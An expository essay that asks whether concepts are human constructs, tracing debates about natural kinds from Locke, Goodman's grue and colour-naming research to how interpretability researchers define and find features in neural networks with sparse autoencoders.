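# Are concepts human constructs? Natural kinds and the interpretation of features in neural networks

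## What the question asks: concepts, kinds and features

A concept is a mental representation that a thinker uses to group things and reason about them together. Someone who has the concept of gold can treat a ring, a coin and a flake in a river pan as samples of one metal, and can expect what she has learned about the metal from the ring to hold for the flake. Philosophers disagree about what makes some concepts better than others. Conventionalists hold that human choices, purposes or psychology set the boundaries of our categories. Realists hold that some groupings are correct because of how the world is, regardless of who does the sorting. Pluralists hold that many groupings are real and that which to use depends on our purposes.

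The disagreement has returned in the study of artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models and image classifiers. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside such a network until its outputs are good enough, so nobody writes the rules it follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out which internal mechanisms produce those outputs. Researchers in this field look for "features", properties such as *curve* or *Golden Gate Bridge* that the network seems to represent. A named feature looks much like a concept, so the philosophers' question applies to it. Is it enough that people understand the feature, or must it also match something? If it must, is that something in the world or in the network?

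### Concepts, categories and kinds

A concept differs from the word that expresses it, since speakers of different languages can share a concept. It also differs from what a person who has it believes about the things it covers. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, calls that stored body of information a conception, and conceptions can be wrong. Shea describes an externalist view, on which what a concept refers to depends partly on facts outside the thinker. On this view, a layperson who thinks that arthritis occurs in muscles still has a concept that refers to inflammation of the joints, so she is mistaken about arthritis rather than thinking of a different disease.

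Whether a concept has a counterpart in the world is a separate question. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, uses "category" for the concept and "kind" for the grouping of things in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of nature rather than people's interests. Plato compares dividing things into such kinds to cutting a carcass at its joints. Kendig (2023), in *Natural kinds*, observes that this comparison assumes that nature is already divided into parts, which conventionalists deny.

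*Are concepts a natural kind?* (Löhr 2023) sets out a more exact criterion from the philosopher Edouard Machery, who draws on Richard Boyd. The members of a natural kind tend to share a large set of scientifically relevant properties, they share them because of some causal mechanism, and the kind is the largest class for which this is true. Because of the last condition, the gold in Swiss vaults is not a kind of its own. It has all the properties of gold, but most gold is elsewhere.

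A cluster is a related but more modest notion. If we measure the density, melting point and electrical resistance of many metal samples and treat the measurements as coordinates, each sample has a place in a three-dimensional space, and samples that lie close together form a cluster. Khalidi favours an account of natural kinds in which members of a kind share a loose set of causally connected properties, none of them strictly required. Such kinds would appear as clusters. But a cluster need not be a natural kind, because clusters depend on which properties someone chose to measure, and samples can lie close together just because of how someone collected them.

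Gold is a clear example of a natural kind. Every gold atom has 79 protons, and as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains, this atomic structure identifies the element and accounts for its colour and malleability. Elements also have sharp boundaries, since no atom can fall between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18. People sorted gold by its appearance for thousands of years before anyone knew about protons, and by the standard of atomic number, some of their sorting was wrong. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a metal that looked like gold but had a different atomic number would not be gold. Strong conventionalists hold that scientists construct even the elements, but this is the example with which realists are most comfortable.

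It is doubtful whether species are natural kinds. One concept defines a species as a group of populations that interbreed and are reproductively isolated from other groups. Another defines it by common descent. The two concepts give different boundaries and different numbers of species, and organisms that reproduce asexually can belong to a species by descent but not by interbreeding. Biologists have found no stretch of genetic material that all fruit flies of the species *Drosophila melanogaster* have and no other organism has. Lineages also change gradually, so no sharp boundary separates an ancestor species from its descendants. Some philosophers and biologists conclude that a species is not a kind but one large individual, spread out in space and time, with organisms as its parts. On this view, a creature just like a cat that evolved on a distant planet would not be a cat, because it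 would belong to the wrong lineage. Even so, biologists can learn about ducks in general by examining a few of them.

Weeds are a clear example of a category based on people's interests. The Weed Science Society of America's *Do you have a weed, noxious weed, invasive weed or “superweed”?* counts any plant as a weed if it causes economic or ecological damage, harms health, or is "undesirable where it is growing". Philosophy Talk's *Is Being Human More Like Being a Weed than Like Being Water?* imagines an alien botanist who knows every biological fact about Earth's plants but can't pick out the weeds until she learns how gardeners talk.

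Categories based on human interests can still be informative. Khalidi distinguishes conventional categories from arbitrary ones. The category of things that are both round and green is arbitrary. Its members, such as some apples and some tennis balls, have nothing else in common, so it supports no further conclusions. "Married" is entirely conventional, yet in many societies married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment. A category can therefore come from human practice and still be a good basis for prediction, which complicates any test that treats predictive success as the mark of a natural kind.

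### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are called that layer's activations. If a layer has 1,000 units, or neurons, its 1,000 activations specify a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in this space gives each unit a fixed weight. To read the activations along a direction, one multiplies each activation by its unit's weight and adds up the results. A single unit corresponds to the direction along one axis.

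Much of the field works on the assumption that networks represent features as directions. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words in language software. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen", as if one direction represented gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) express the assumption as a formula in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and strength x₁, and so on for the other features, the activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … . Although this sum is simple, the network may use arbitrarily complicated calculations to get from the pixels of a photograph to the strength of *dog snout*.

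Interpretation would be easy if every feature had its own neuron. In the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, many neurons seem to respond to one thing, such as a curve. This appears to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained very small networks to compress five invented features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

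The pentagon shows how superposition works and when it fails. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one includes about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) of any feature on the next. If a single feature is present with strength 1, its own direction reads 1, the two neighbours read 0.31 and the remaining two read −0.81. A filter that removes negative and small positive readings recovers the right answer. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, both with strength 1, their sum points exactly along the direction between them, with strength 0.62. The activations are then identical to those produced by a weak occurrence of the middle feature, which is absent. The arrangement therefore works only if such coincidences are rare. Real layers have far more room than two dimensions provide, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially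 with the number of dimensions. The experiments show that superposition occurs in toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result would carry over to real ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap in this way, researchers need a way to separate them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that they train for this purpose on the activations of the first. It contains a dictionary of directions, typically many more than the layer has dimensions, and each entry is called a latent. Given a list of activations, the SAE assigns a strength to every latent, which is zero for most of them. It then multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the original list.

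Training reduces a loss, a measure of how badly the SAE is doing, which has two parts. The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The sparsity penalty grows with the use of latents. In a common early version, it is the sum of all their strengths, multiplied by a weight that the researcher picks. Increasing the weight makes the SAE use fewer latents but reconstruct the original numbers less accurately.

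Neither part of the loss depends on whether people can understand a latent or on how the first network later uses its activations. The idea that sparse latents will be readable is a hypothesis. According to *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, much work with SAEs assumes in practice that every latent stands for a simple feature that people can interpret on its own. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's output more modestly, as a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the training data well, with no guarantee that it is the only such set. The experimenter's settings also affect how many latents there are and how fine-grained they are.

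The pentagon shows how the loss can mislead. Suppose an SAE has learned all five directions perfectly, and two non-neighbouring features occur together at full strength. Their two latents at strength 1 rebuild the activations exactly, but so does the single latent between them at strength 0.62. The penalty is 2 for the pair and 0.62 for the single latent, so the loss is lower when the SAE reports a feature that is not there. Squaring the errors causes a different distortion, because an SAE then reduces its loss most by capturing whatever shows up strongly in the activations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, warn that networks may represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones, so an analysis of representations can give a lopsided picture of the system.

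### Three attempts to define "feature"

All this leaves open what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and were not fully satisfied with any of them.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature, meaning any rule that assigns a number to each image or text. This admits too much, because *cat plus car* and *cat minus car* are functions of an image just as *cat* and *car* are, yet they look like mixtures of features. A theory of kinds would have the same fault if it admitted every set, including the set of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as an example of arbitrary classification. The definition also leaves out the observation that made features interesting, that the same ones seem to form in one network after another.

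Restricting features instead to properties that people understand would exclude too much. AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might have found a chemical structure that matters for folding but that no chemist yet recognises, and Elhage and colleagues want to be able to call that a feature. Under this restriction, AlphaFold would also gain a feature without changing if chemists came to understand the structure, an odder consequence that they do not mention.

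The working definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* is that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. *Curve* qualifies, because curve detectors turn up across sufficiently sophisticated vision models, and AlphaFold's unknown structure could qualify too. The paper calls the definition slightly circular and expresses little attachment to it. The definition also makes the features of an existing network depend on a larger one that perhaps nobody has built, and it doesn't specify how large is large enough. If one network has a neuron for curves and a larger one has separate neurons for tight and shallow curves, it is hard to say whether *curve* is still a feature or was only ever a coarse mixture of two.

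### Vehicle and content

All three definitions make a feature a property of the input. Other researchers use the word for something inside the network. For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is a subspace, meaning a line, plane or larger flat region in the space of a layer's activity, and experiments must determine whether it means anything. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain this confusion using a distinction that philosophers of mind routinely draw between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, and its content, which is the outside condition it represents. The post *what the hell is a representation anyway* illustrates the difference with a map, where the lines on the paper are the vehicles and the territory is the content. In an image classifier, the content may be *dog head*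 and the vehicle may be a neuron or a direction in activation space.

It is clearer to use "feature" for the content and to call the carrier a vehicle, a direction or a neuron. A latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is then a proposed vehicle, and its label is a guess at its content. Researchers would need to study contents to learn whether a language model represents causes among real things or only patterns among words, but vehicles to learn whether one neuron or a direction spread over hundreds carries a given content.

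Philosophers also disagree about what gives a vehicle its content. Suppose a direction becomes active for nearly every picture of a cat and then for a picture of a fox. Its content may be *cat*, in which case the network has mistaken the fox for a cat, as the layperson mistakes a muscle pain for arthritis. Or its content may be *cat-shaped thing*, in which case there is no mistake. The inputs that activate the direction are not enough to settle this, so rival theories also appeal to what the direction causes the network to do, the network's training examples or the direction's relations with other vehicles.

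### Three questions to ask of a feature

Once we distinguish a feature's vehicle from its content, "is this a real feature?" becomes three questions: can people understand it, does its content match a kind in the world, and is its vehicle a unit the model computes with? Realism can apply to both content and vehicle, because a network is also part of the world and may have divisions of its own. Williams and colleagues note that interpretability researchers already speak of "carving neural networks at their joints", but they doubt that a network has only one set of joints.

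The questions need different evidence. Researchers often test understanding by having a language model write a description of a latent and then checking how well the description predicts when the latent becomes active on new text. Finding out whether the content is a kind requires studying the world, as chemists did with gold. Finding out whether the model uses a vehicle requires intervening on the vehicle and checking whether the output changes as the supposed content would predict. Joshi and colleagues use refusal, a language model's declining to answer a harmful request, to illustrate the difference between decoding information from a model and showing that the model uses it. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable there, but an earlier layer may carry other information that produces both the activations and the refusal. Even a successful intervention shows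 only that changing the activations at that layer alters refusals under the conditions tested, and other parts of the network may have the same effect.

The answers to these questions can differ for the same feature. Suppose a language model's activations reveal whether a text is about gold, but deleting the direction that carries this information does not change the output. The content is understandable and gold is a natural kind, but the model does not compute with that direction. Understandable labels can also be easy to produce. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatic descriptions scored well even on random structure. AlphaFold's unrecognised chemical structure would be a real pattern in proteins that the system uses but for which no human has a concept. A neuron that responds to cats and cars takes part in the computation, but its content as a whole is neither a kind nor something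 people have a concept of. A network that steers a weeding robot may well compute with a direction for *weed*, which any gardener would understand but which is not a botanical category.

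## The case that concepts are human constructs

The classic statement of conventionalism about kinds is Locke's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690). Locke started from the claim that everything that exists is particular, so there are individual horses but no horse in general. On his account, people form general ideas by leaving out what distinguishes individuals. Someone who knows Peter and Paul forms the idea of a man by keeping only what they share. If she then drops the human shape and keeps a living body that senses and moves by itself, she has the idea of an animal. Locke concluded that sorts of things are "the workmanship of the understanding".

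### Locke's nominal essences

Locke thought that philosophers had confused two meanings of "essence". The real essence of a gold ring is the hidden arrangement of its parts, which causes its colour, its weight and the way it melts. Its nominal essence is the list of qualities people go by when they call it gold, such as being yellow, heavy and malleable. In his view, only the nominal essence determines what kind a thing belongs to. Some gold, for example, is as brittle as glass under a hammer, so it counts as gold only for speakers whose list omits malleability.

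Locke had several arguments that people, rather than nature, draw the boundaries between kinds. One was that nobody knew the real essences of things, so nobody could sort by them, any more than a blind man could sort things by colour. Physicists have since removed this obstacle for gold by discovering atomic number. Another argument was that people define the same kind by different qualities. Children call anything yellow and shining gold, while adults add weight and other qualities. People even disagreed about who counted as human. An abbot of Saint Martin was so misshapen at birth that those present debated whether to baptise him, and in the end they declared him a man provisionally. Locke argued that if nature had drawn the boundary, people's ideas of it would not vary so much. A realist can reply that they vary because some people are mistaken, so variation alone does not show that nature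 drew no boundary.

Locke's argument from watches is harder to answer, because it grants full knowledge of the mechanism. A watchmaker knows that some watches have four wheels and others five, and that some are regulated with a spiral spring and others with hogs' bristles. Locke held that the mechanism doesn't settle which of these differences makes a new sort of watch, and that new sorts exist only for people who form separate ideas of them and name them. The same problem arises for atoms. Every tin atom has 50 protons, but stable tin atoms come in ten varieties with different numbers of neutrons. A complete description of the atoms includes both numbers. Chemists sort by protons because protons govern how atoms combine, and a conventionalist will say that this choice reflects what chemists want to know.

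Locke thought that we draw the boundaries between kinds of natural substances, but he granted that nature makes many things alike. Nobody forms the idea of a real animal by joining the voice of a sheep to the shape of a horse, and people who ignored such facts could not make themselves understood. He thought we are freer in forming ideas of actions and institutions. English speakers, for example, treated stabbing as a distinct way of killing because they had a word for it, but they had no separate words for killing with a sword and killing with a hatchet.

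### Naturalness as a fact about the mind

That leaves open why people notice some likenesses and ignore others. One modern answer is that human minds have their own standards of similarity, and a natural category is one that suits them. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has developed this answer in detail, and Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) explain and criticise his theory in *Conceptual spaces*. For colour, researchers ask people how similar various shades look and use the answers to calculate a space in which similar shades lie close together. Its dimensions are hue (which runs in a circle), saturation and brightness. A property such as green is a region of this space, and it is natural only if the region is convex, meaning that everything between any two points in the region is also in it. Green is convex because any shade between two greens is green, but "green or orange" is not, because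 yellow lies between them.

The philosopher David Lewis had already rejected theories of this type in 1983, calling them psychologistic. He objected that they get the order of explanation backwards. Many properties fit everything that people have ever said and done with the word "green". Lewis held that the word refers to one of them partly because that property is more natural than its rivals. If so, it would be circular to say that the property is natural because people think about it.

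Gärdenfors can escape the circle because he denies that words refer directly to things in the world. In his theory, "water" refers to a concept, which is a region in a mental space. But this worsens a problem he saw himself, which is that someone could choose a space in which any favourite property comes out as natural. Scholz and Vosgerau give the example of "cat-or-electron". Gärdenfors replies that people's concepts have evolved to fit reality through successful and unsuccessful dealings with it, and that we would have died out if they did not work. Scholz and Vosgerau think this reply is too weak, because the theory still fails to distinguish natural kinds from fictional ones. Locke had accepted a similar consequence, writing that the idea of a unicorn is as steady and permanent as that of a horse. The appeal to evolution also supports realists on one point, because if our concepts work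 because they have adapted to reality, then something about reality explains why other concepts would have worked less well.

### Why counting shared properties fails

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem, which he named after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling, that rules out one way of measuring similarity without relying on minds. The proposal is to count shared properties, so that two peas are similar because they have many in common, while a raven and a writing desk are dissimilar because they have few.

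Suppose the world contains only four things: two ducklings, a cygnet and a rake. Each thing is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible groups, including the empty one and the one that contains everything. A group that contains both ducklings can include or leave out the cygnet, and can include or leave out the rake, so the ducklings share four groups: the ducklings alone, the ducklings with the cygnet, the ducklings with the rake, and all four things together. One duckling and the rake also share four groups, as does every other pair. With n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² groups.

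This becomes an argument about similarity when we add some assumptions about properties. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets it out as follows:

1. The number of possible predicates true of both of two different things is the same whichever two we pick, and so is the number true of only one of them.
2. Every possible predicate stands for a property.
3. How much two things resemble each other depends only on how many properties they share and how many they do not.
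4. Therefore any two different things resemble each other to the same degree.

If we measure resemblance by dividing the number of properties two things share by the number that at least one of them has, each pair in the example scores 4/12, or one third. By this measure, a duckling resembles a rake as much as it resembles another duckling.

Since nobody can believe this, one of the assumptions must be false. Many philosophers deny that every predicate stands for a property. "Is a duckling or a rake," for example, seems too contrived to count as a way in which two things are alike. Blumson argues that several versions of this reply fail. If we count only properties that something has, we remove predicates that are true of nothing, but no pair shared those anyway, so the score is still one third. If we count only the most specific possible descriptions, every pair scores zero, because each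 thing satisfies exactly one description and different things satisfy different ones. We could also count only the fundamental properties in physics, such as mass and charge, but peas don't typically resemble each other in those respects.

Blumson instead drops the assumption that only the number of properties matters, and gives some properties more weight. If the grouping that contains just the two ducklings counts ten times as much as each of the others, the ducklings' score rises to 13 out of 21, or 0.62, while the score for a duckling and the rake falls to 4 out of 21, or 0.19. But the same arithmetic would make one duckling and the rake the similar pair if we gave the extra weight to their grouping instead.

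Conventionalists say that people supply the weights by caring about some respects and not others. Quine (1969) raised the same problem when he wrote that defining similarity by shared properties leaves us with the unpromising task of deciding what counts as a property. But the theorem shows only that logic and counting do not supply the weights, so they could still come from either people or the world. Blumson weights properties by their "naturalness or importance", and a realist would choose naturalness. The argument therefore defeats the idea that we can measure similarity just by counting shared properties, but conventionalists need a further reason to think that nothing outside us makes one weighting better than another.

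### Grue and the record of past use

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about prediction seems to provide such a reason. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treated this puzzle and the ugly duckling as examples of the same kind of relativity, and proved a general theorem that covers both.

Goodman invented the predicate "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, such as 1 January 2031, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If these observations are good evidence that all emeralds are green, they should be equally good evidence that all emeralds are grue. But if all emeralds are green, an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green, whereas if all emeralds are grue, it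 will be blue. The observations fit both generalisations, so the choice between them must rest on something else.

Which predicates look simple depends on which ones we start with, so Goodman rejected the objection that "grue" is defective because its definition mentions a date while "green" just describes a colour. He invented a second predicate, "bleen", which swaps the two colours: a thing is bleen if someone examines it before 2031 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green": a thing is green if someone examines it before 2031 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

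Philosophers call a predicate projectible if its observed cases support conclusions about unobserved ones. Goodman explains why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not by pointing to their history. People have used "green" and equivalent words in many predictions, so it is well entrenched, while nobody has used "grue" that way. On his account, when two generalisations fit the evidence equally well but conflict, we should reject the one whose predicate is much less entrenched. A new scientific term can inherit entrenchment from related terms already in use.

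On this account, the difference between a good and a bad prediction depends partly on how people have used words. This is a strong form of conventionalism, because it applies to the categories on which science depends. It is also hard to accept. If our ancestors had made their predictions with "grue", then under Goodman's rule we would have to expect blue emeralds in 2031. We can't say that "green" is better because it has been more successful, since until the date arrives "grue" predictions about emeralds would have come true just as often. Goodman thought that asking for a guarantee of success was a mistake, and that philosophers could only describe carefully which predictions we accept as good. Realists hold instead that green things share something that grue things do not.

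Gärdenfors has a psychological alternative. If we add time as a dimension to the space of colours, the grue region consists of green before the date and blue after it, and that region is not convex. A line from a green point well before the date to a blue point just after the date passes through turquoise before the date, which is outside the region. But someone could draw another space with grue and bleen in place of hue, and in that space the green region would not be convex. The first space has the advantage that it fits how people judge similarity. This is a good explanation of why nobody is tempted to expect blue emeralds, but it gives us no reason to think that the emeralds will be green.

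### Whales, fish and King Solomon

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends conventionalism by appealing to everyday purposes in his essay *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019). The essay opens with people who argue that the Bible is fallible because it calls the whale that swallowed Jonah a big fish, and whales are not fish. Fischer (2023) notes in *Whale tales* that the Hebrew text reads *dag gadol*, "a great fish", while the Greek translation has a phrase for a huge whale or sea monster. Alexander concedes that the animal may have been a fish, but he mainly argues that the ancient Hebrews would have made no mistake in calling a whale a fish, even if they had sequenced the genome of every animal in the sea.

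Alexander starts from the premise that people draw category boundaries for practical purposes, and that different purposes call for different boundaries. He imagines King Solomon running one ministry for *dag*, the creatures of the water, and another for *behemah*, the beasts of the land. Hunting whales requires ships, whatever the whale's ancestry, so whales belong with the first ministry. He adds that someone may know everything about a whale's lungs, blood and descent and still group it with tuna. Since she has no false belief about whales, Alexander concludes that her grouping can't be false either, only better or worse for her purposes.

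He compares this to drawing a border. In a passage that *Borders Are Subjective* quotes, he writes that there is no one correct border between Israel and Palestine. Whoever draws it makes trade-offs, and some choices would be much stupider than others, but even those would not be "factually incorrect".

An American court had to decide whether whales were fish. In 1818 New York State required inspection of all fish oil and taxed it. Samuel Judd, a merchant with three barrels of spermaceti, a waxy substance from the heads of sperm whales, turned the inspector away, arguing that scientific authorities did not count whales as fish. The historian D. Graham Burnett, who wrote a book about the trial, described the dispute in an interview (Najafi 2007). The jury found that the whale was a fish. Wiggins, in *The Jonah Treatment*, sees the verdict as a defeat of science by people loyal to the Bible.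 On Alexander's view, the jury could have reached it without making any mistake about zoology, because the question was what a tax law should cover.

The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* goes further, arguing that zoologists can discover a great deal about whales but not what a fish is, since "fish" is a word of ordinary language. On this view, whales were fish until educated people stopped calling them that. This is a reasonable account of the word, but it does little to support the larger claim that our categories have no correct boundaries. Biologists discovered that whales breathe air and descend from land mammals, and they would have needed some category to express this even if everyone had kept using "fish" for anything that swims.

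In *Are some categories (“whales as mammals”) more useful than others*, one commenter objects to Alexander with an example from astronomy. Ancient Hindu astronomers recognised nine *graha*, a word that now means planet. These were the Sun, the Moon, the five planets visible to the naked eye, and the two points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's. The category suited their purpose of following and predicting the positions of moving points in the sky. But it was a poor basis for finding a common explanation, because two of the nine are not bodies. The commenter concludes that categories made for human purposes are bad for knowledge.

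The reply in the same exchange is that understanding the universe is one of our purposes, so some categories can be better for it without being the only true ones. Alexander never claimed that the choice was completely arbitrary. This answers the objection as stated, but conventionalists still have to explain why astronomers can choose explanation as their goal yet can't choose which categories will achieve it. The realist essay *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* makes this point about dolphins, arguing that the old category of fish was good enough for sailors but missed a division that further knowledge revealed.

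### When people respond to being classified

In *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995), the philosopher Ian Hacking based another argument on the fact that people, unlike whales, respond to how they are classified. Experts describe a type of person, and the people they classify learn about the description. Whether they accept or resist it, they may start to behave and think of themselves differently. Doctors, teachers and families also treat them differently. Eventually the original description no longer fits, so the experts revise it, and the process starts again. Hacking called this a looping effect.

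One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality. Around 1970 psychiatrists regarded it as extremely rare. Over the next two decades some therapists began to look for it, books and television made it familiar, and North American clinicians diagnosed thousands of cases. The typical number of personalities per patient also rose, from two or three to many more. Hacking thought that the patients' distress was real, and that the diagnosis had given them a new way to experience and express it.

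This goes further than Locke, who held that people draw the boundaries around similarities that nature has made. In a looping kind, classification helps to make the people in the group alike. But this is a claim about what causes the similarity, and the similarity can still be real. Breeders who sorted dogs by type helped to create the poodle, yet poodles do resemble one another, and someone can be wrong about what they are like. Similarly, patients may share symptoms because of a diagnosis, and researchers can still discover what the symptoms are. However, they can't treat the group as fixed while they study it, or assume that it would have existed without them. The argument also doesn't extend to gold, because gold atoms don't change in response to how chemists classify them.

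### What colour words show

Researchers can test Locke's argument from variation by comparing categories across cultures. Different cultures should arrive at similar categories if people pick out structure that is already there, and at different ones if people impose it. *The What and Why of Categories* notes that philosophers, psychologists and anthropologists have long debated which is right. Colour is a good test case because hue varies continuously, so a rainbow has no gaps to mark where one colour ends and another begins.

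The largest body of evidence is the World Color Survey, for which field linguists interviewed speakers of 110 unwritten languages in the late 1970s, with an average of 24 speakers per language. They used 330 coloured chips, of which 320 covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness and ten ran from white through grey to black. Each speaker named the chips one at a time, then pointed to the best examples of each colour word on a chart of all the chips.

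The languages differ a great deal. Some have only a few basic colour words where English has eleven, and many have a single word for both green and blue. But the differences have limits. In 2003 Paul Kay and Terry Regier calculated the centre of each colour category in each language and measured how closely the centres from different languages clustered. To see how much clustering chance would produce, they made 1,000 artificial versions of the data, each time shifting each language's categories around the circle of hues by a random amount. The real categories clustered more tightly than those in any artificial version.

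Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Naftali Tishby offered an explanation in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018) that treats a colour vocabulary as a code. A speaker sees a colour and says a word, and a listener works out from the word roughly what the speaker saw. The code's complexity is the amount of information about the colour, in bits, that the speaker puts into the choice of word. Its accuracy is the amount of information about the colour that the listener gets from the word. More words allow greater accuracy but make the code more complex.

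Some vocabularies are better than others of the same complexity. Suppose there are only four colours, red, orange, green and blue, and all are equally common. A vocabulary with a word for each colour takes two bits, while one with two words that each cover two colours takes one bit. If one word covers red and orange and the other covers green and blue, a listener who guesses the wrong colour will still be close. Grouping red with green and orange with blue also takes one bit, but the listener's mistakes are much larger.

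For real colours, Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated the best vocabularies by minimising complexity − β × accuracy, where β sets the weight given to accuracy. The best vocabularies for different values of β form a curve showing the greatest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. The 110 languages in the survey and English all came close to this curve, with values of β only slightly above 1. They differed mostly in their position along it, with some being more complex and more accurate than others. The calculated vocabularies also resembled the actual ones, including in where the boundaries between colour categories fell.

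Conventionalists can fairly conclude that no language has the correct set of colour words. A language with one word for green and blue strikes a different balance from English rather than missing a fact, and the best balance depends on how much people need to communicate about colour. The limits also depend partly on human vision, because Zaslavsky and colleagues measured the listener's errors by how different two colours look to people. A species with different eyes would have a different curve. This fits the psychological version of conventionalism better than the view that each culture simply decides.

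Realists can conclude that variation between cultures is weaker evidence than Locke supposed. The vocabularies here vary, as he said they would if people made the categories themselves, but almost all the alternatives people could have invented would be worse, because of facts that no community chose. However, these are mostly facts about human vision and communication. A realist who wants divisions that don't depend on who does the sorting has to look to cases such as gold, where a hidden structure explains why the visible properties go together.

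## The argument that understandable features are enough

If people set the boundaries of colours, weeds and fish to suit themselves, it may seem odd to demand more of the features that researchers find in a neural network. A conventionalist could argue as follows:

1. All concepts are human constructs.
2. People interpret a model to understand it, to predict what it will do or to steer it, which means changing its behaviour from the inside.
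3. A feature that people understand can serve these aims whether or not it matches an underlying cluster.
4. Therefore a good interpretation does not need features that match underlying clusters.

Interpretability researchers rarely discuss the first premise, but many defend something close to the second and third. However, "underlying cluster" could mean a cluster in the world or one inside the model. The argument gives good reasons to stop requiring a match with the world, but much weaker reasons to stop requiring a match with the model.

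### Why readable directions are worth having

Some researchers think the main value of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is describing activations in terms people can understand. A list of every neuron's activation already describes a layer's activations completely, while an SAE's reconstruction always contains some error. Researchers accept the error because a person can make sense of a few latents with labels like *Arabic text*, but not of thousands of neuron activations.

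*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), an essay on automating interpretability, argues that sparse features are good because humans can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. It describes a system in which one network, the encoder, turns a model's activations into a short list of concepts. A second network, the decoder, must answer questions about the model's behaviour from that list alone. If a person took the decoder's place, training could favour the concepts that best help people answer, which would make human understanding the explicit goal of the method.

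An older method, concept-activation vectors, also begins with human concepts. Been Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben 2023) discusses it among the ways of looking for concepts in networks. The user picks a concept, such as *striped*, and collects some pictures that show it and some that do not. A simple classifier then finds a direction in activation space that separates the two sets, and the user checks whether moving along this direction makes the model more likely to answer "zebra". The result is always readable because the user chose the concept. But in a layer with 1,000 units, some direction will almost always separate 100 pictures from another 100, even if they were sorted at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure many times with different random pictures to filter out meaningless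 directions.

### Finding a concept that nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make the best practical case for readable latents in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They try to explain why SAEs have done badly in large comparisons while researchers keep finding new uses for them. They argue that SAEs are less good at acting on concepts the user names in advance, but very good at finding concepts the user could not have named. A concept is unknown in their sense if the researcher does not yet know that it answers her question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, she may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts which headlines people click on.

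One of their examples is a method for studying news headlines. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines and select the latents that best predict how many readers engage with them. A language model then describes what the headlines that activate each latent have in common, such as protest or economic inequality. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protest attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. A similar study looked for properties of chatbot answers that predict which ones people prefer. It found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability.

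These cases support the third premise because the latent only has to give the researchers a good idea. Once they have thought of protest as a possible cause, they can label the headlines for protest directly and stop using the SAE. The latent may have missed half of the headlines about protest, or responded to some irrelevant quirk of the text, but they can check this against the labels. Peng and colleagues point out that an unreliable latent does much less harm here than when someone relies on it to detect or steer a concept.

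Another of their examples concerns the model itself. A language model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for *rabbit* was active before the model wrote any of the second line, which did end in "rabbit". The latent's readable label suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, but only facts about the model could support this hypothesis. The researchers could not test it by labelling poems, so they intervened on the model's activations to confirm it. The latent's content also had to be precise, because activity in a latent for all animals would have been poor evidence that the model had chosen a particular rhyme.

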